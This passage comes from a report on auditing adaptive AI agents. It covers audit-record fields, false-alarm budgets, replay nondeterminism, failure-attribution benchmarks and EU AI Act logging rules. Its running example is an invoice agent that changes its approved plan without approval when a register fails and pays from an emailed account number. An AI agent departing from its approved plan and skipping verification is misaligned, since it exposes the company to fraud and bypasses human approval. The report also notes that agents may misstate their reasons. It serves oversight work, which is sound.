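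The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these assumptions. Kekatos and colleagues tested a payee rule with memory, and it flagged 24 percent of a small set of ordinary banking runs. At that rate, the payment check alone would raise about 2,400 false alarms, which would take 80 hours to review. The company would then need a more precise rule, or a program that repeats the register lookup before it alerts anyone.

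With 20 hours of reviewer time a month and the original 2 percent rate, reviewers could handle every payment alarm and have almost five hours left. In that time they could read about 140 of the 400 announced revisions, starting with those that break a causal link before an irreversible action, which a program can identify. The payment rule stops more unverified payments than these reviews do, but it covers only one kind of harm, so the reviews are still worth doing. For example, a person who reads the revision might object to the agent searching the whole inbox, which no rule forbade.

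Auditors should spend some of their time on unannounced revisions. These occur in only 1 percent of runs, so a random sample would rarely include one. If the surprises leave errors in the log, auditors can sample from the runs with a logged error instead, where about one in five would contain an unannounced revision. But *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes on average to label the failures in one run. At that speed, reading all 500 runs with a surprise would take about 180 hours.

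### Two runs with the same list of actions

Suppose an auditor has the logs of two runs that list the same actions in the same order. In both, the agent read the invoice, matched it, called the register, read the supplier's email, got approval, paid and recorded the payment. In one run, the register returned the account number, and the agent opened the email only to check a delivery date. In the other, the register failed and the agent took the account number from the email. If the email was genuine, the account numbers in the two payments could also match. To tell whether the agent verified the account, the auditor needs the register's responses and the source of each account number.

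In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested a very similar fault. They generated 312 traces of workflows that update a ticket, document or order. In 216 of them, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and every later action worked until a final check found the mismatch. Five language models then had to find the step where the error began.

Depending on the model, the models found the source of the failure in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases when they had the full trace. With a log of event types, statuses, tool names and arguments, they could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the source at most 0.5 percent of the time. When only the content of the decisions was removed, meaning which reference a component had selected, no model found the source in any case. All the faults came from one generator, so the percentages may not apply to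 real logs. But the invoice error has the same form, a valid payment to an account that came from the wrong source.

Zhu and Pu also made pairs of traces that looked identical but had different sources of error, so the only correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Even when the instructions stressed this, two of the five models named a single source every time. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore include a few such cases to check whether it ever answers that the evidence is insufficient.

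Evidence from real failures also indicates that action logs record too little. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded everything each agent received, as well as what it produced, in 220 failed runs. Given the full trace, their main method found the decisive step in 30 percent of runs. This fell to 19 percent without the inputs and 17 percent without the task and system descriptions as well.

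### What to record when the plan changes

An audit record for an adaptive run needs an entry for each revision, written by the surrounding program when the revision happens. For the invoice run, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan versions | Version 1: the six approved steps. Version 2: an email search replaces the register lookup |
| Trigger | Three calls to the register between 10:40 and 10:42, all returning "service unavailable" |
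| Evidence seen | A copy of the supplier's email, with sender and time; the account number in the payment came from it |
| Options refused | Waiting, because the invoice was due that day (the agent's explanation); no record that the agent considered calling a clerk |
| Plan distance | 2 from the last approved version; link from verification to payment broken |
| Approval | Manager approved version 1 at 10:15 and the payment at 10:50; nobody approved version 2 |

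The approval entry shows that the manager signed the payment after the change, but had not seen the new plan. The entries on evidence and options show that the outage justified changing the plan, but not in this way, because the agent could have passed the invoice to a clerk.

"Options refused" covers both the alternatives the agent rejected and the actions a monitor blocked. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a controlling program that records every proposal it declines and the rule it would have broken, in a log that allows additions but no deletions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Alternatives the agent rejected are harder to record than blocked actions, because often the only evidence is the model's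 own account, which may leave out or misstate its reasons. The record should therefore mark such accounts as the agent's, as the table does for waiting.

The evidence field has to connect each important tool argument to its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, lists influence on tool arguments among the relations that records of language-model agents need in addition to those covered by general data provenance standards. The source can also be an instruction file. In a test case from *TRACE* (2026), a payment agent's instructions contain an outdated limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000, so it sends a $45,000 invoice through the standard process instead of to procurement. An auditor who saw only the agent's actions would blame the agent, even though it followed its instructions. The record should therefore identify the version of every policy file the agent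 used.

Storage is unlikely to limit how much the company records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a chain of records in which cryptographic hashes make later changes detectable, and gives 512 bytes per record as an illustration. At that size, 10,000 invoice runs a month with 20 records each would produce about 100 megabytes. The emails and register responses that the records point to would take more space. They contain personal and financial data, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

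### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

An auditor without such a record may not be able to reconstruct the decision by giving the agent the same invoice again, because the register may be back by then and someone may have deleted the email. The rerun also must not send real money. The auditor therefore needs a test environment that returns the original responses, which is possible only if somebody recorded them.

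The model may choose differently even when its inputs are identical. Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, reduces random variation in the output but does not always eliminate it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero contained 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. They differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the numerical results. Software designed to remove this effect produced the same text all 1,000 times, but a different graphics processor or software version can still change the output.

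A small difference can change the whole run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same coding task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the runs then followed different strategies and ended with opposite outcomes. The invoice agent could likewise search its inbox in one run and call a clerk in another.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by recording each model output along with the other inputs that can vary, and by reporting how often a replay produces the same action. An auditor can play back the recorded outputs to reconstruct what happened, or ask the model for new ones to measure how often it would repeat the action. If the agent uses the email in 14 of 20 reruns of the outage, the company has a recurring problem. If it uses the email in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95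 percent confidence), and the original payment is still a violation.

### Locating the decisive error

After a failed run, an auditor wants to know which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed using language models to find it. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. With GPT-4o, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, but the best method for naming the exact step was right only 14.2 percent. In the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. The methods were more useful for finding which agent in a system caused the most failures over many runs.

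The definition of the decisive error affects who gets the blame. If a fraudster received the money, the decisive error as Zhang, Yin and colleagues define it is using the account number from the email. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Under their definition, the decisive error is the approval if that step was supposed to include checking where the account number came from.

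Both definitions also require a failed outcome. If the email was genuine, the supplier got its money and there was no failure to explain, even though the agent broke the same rule. An auditor who investigates only failed runs will miss violations in runs that happened to succeed.

Newer methods do better, partly because they track how information passes between steps. In Deng, Zheng and colleagues' *DeFA* (2026), a language model lists which earlier content each step used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct list of films, another agent overlooked one of them in a comparison, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong answer to the comparison. It reconstructs these dependencies after the run, and they are close to causal links. For the invoice agent, the same procedure would trace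 the payment back to the email.

Long runs remain difficult to audit. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error. The paper's method first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in earlier instructions. People also found these runs hard to judge, and two annotators labelling the same run independently chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time.

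| Study | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Best earlier method: exact step | Best method: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 | Natural | None | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 220 | Natural | 28.1% | 33.3%, using reruns |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | Natural | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 from Who&When Pro | Injected | 72.0% | 80.3% |
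| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 | Natural | 13.2% | 24.1% |

The studies used different models and runs of different lengths, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The 80.3 percent figure needs particular caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains originally successful runs that failed after an error was injected into each. This method gives reliable labels, but an injected error can stand out from the surrounding text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that reads the reasoning of one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found 95 to 100 percent of the injected errors in the two systems whose logs include reasoning.

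On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7 percent of injected errors but 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of injected errors and 54.5 percent of natural ones. Rankings based on injected errors may therefore be a poor guide to which method will work on a company's own failures. Deng and colleagues also improved on earlier methods for natural failures, which is better evidence that following dependencies helps.

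At these accuracies, a language model can suggest where an auditor should start reading, but its answer is too weak as evidence to assign blame. Written rules can narrow the search further. AgentRx derives constraints from tool descriptions and company policies, tests them at every step and gives the violations to a model that picks the decisive one. Barke and colleagues report that this improved step accuracy by 75 percent on average over earlier work. In their four sets of failed runs, 18 to 33 percent of the decisive errors were failures to follow instructions or the plan.

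A company that already has its preconditions in writing can do part of this without a language model. A program that checks the invoice trace against them will stop at the payment because no accepted source supplied "account verified". The auditor can then look for the step that should have supplied it. The program will stop there even if the payment reached the right account by luck.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

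The EU AI Act will require logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Annex III date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but one that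 only pays suppliers probably would not.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, the logging has to be appropriate to the intended purpose. The article doesn't mention plan versions, triggers or refused options, so a company could argue that a list of actions is enough. But such a list may not show why an adaptive agent created a risk.

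Technical standards may make the duty more specific. A draft European standard on logging, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. As of June, neither this draft nor the related international standard was final (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

Companies that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months may be too short for payments, because a supplier might not complain about a missing payment until eight months later. The company would then need the register's error message and the email from the day of the payment to find out what the agent did.
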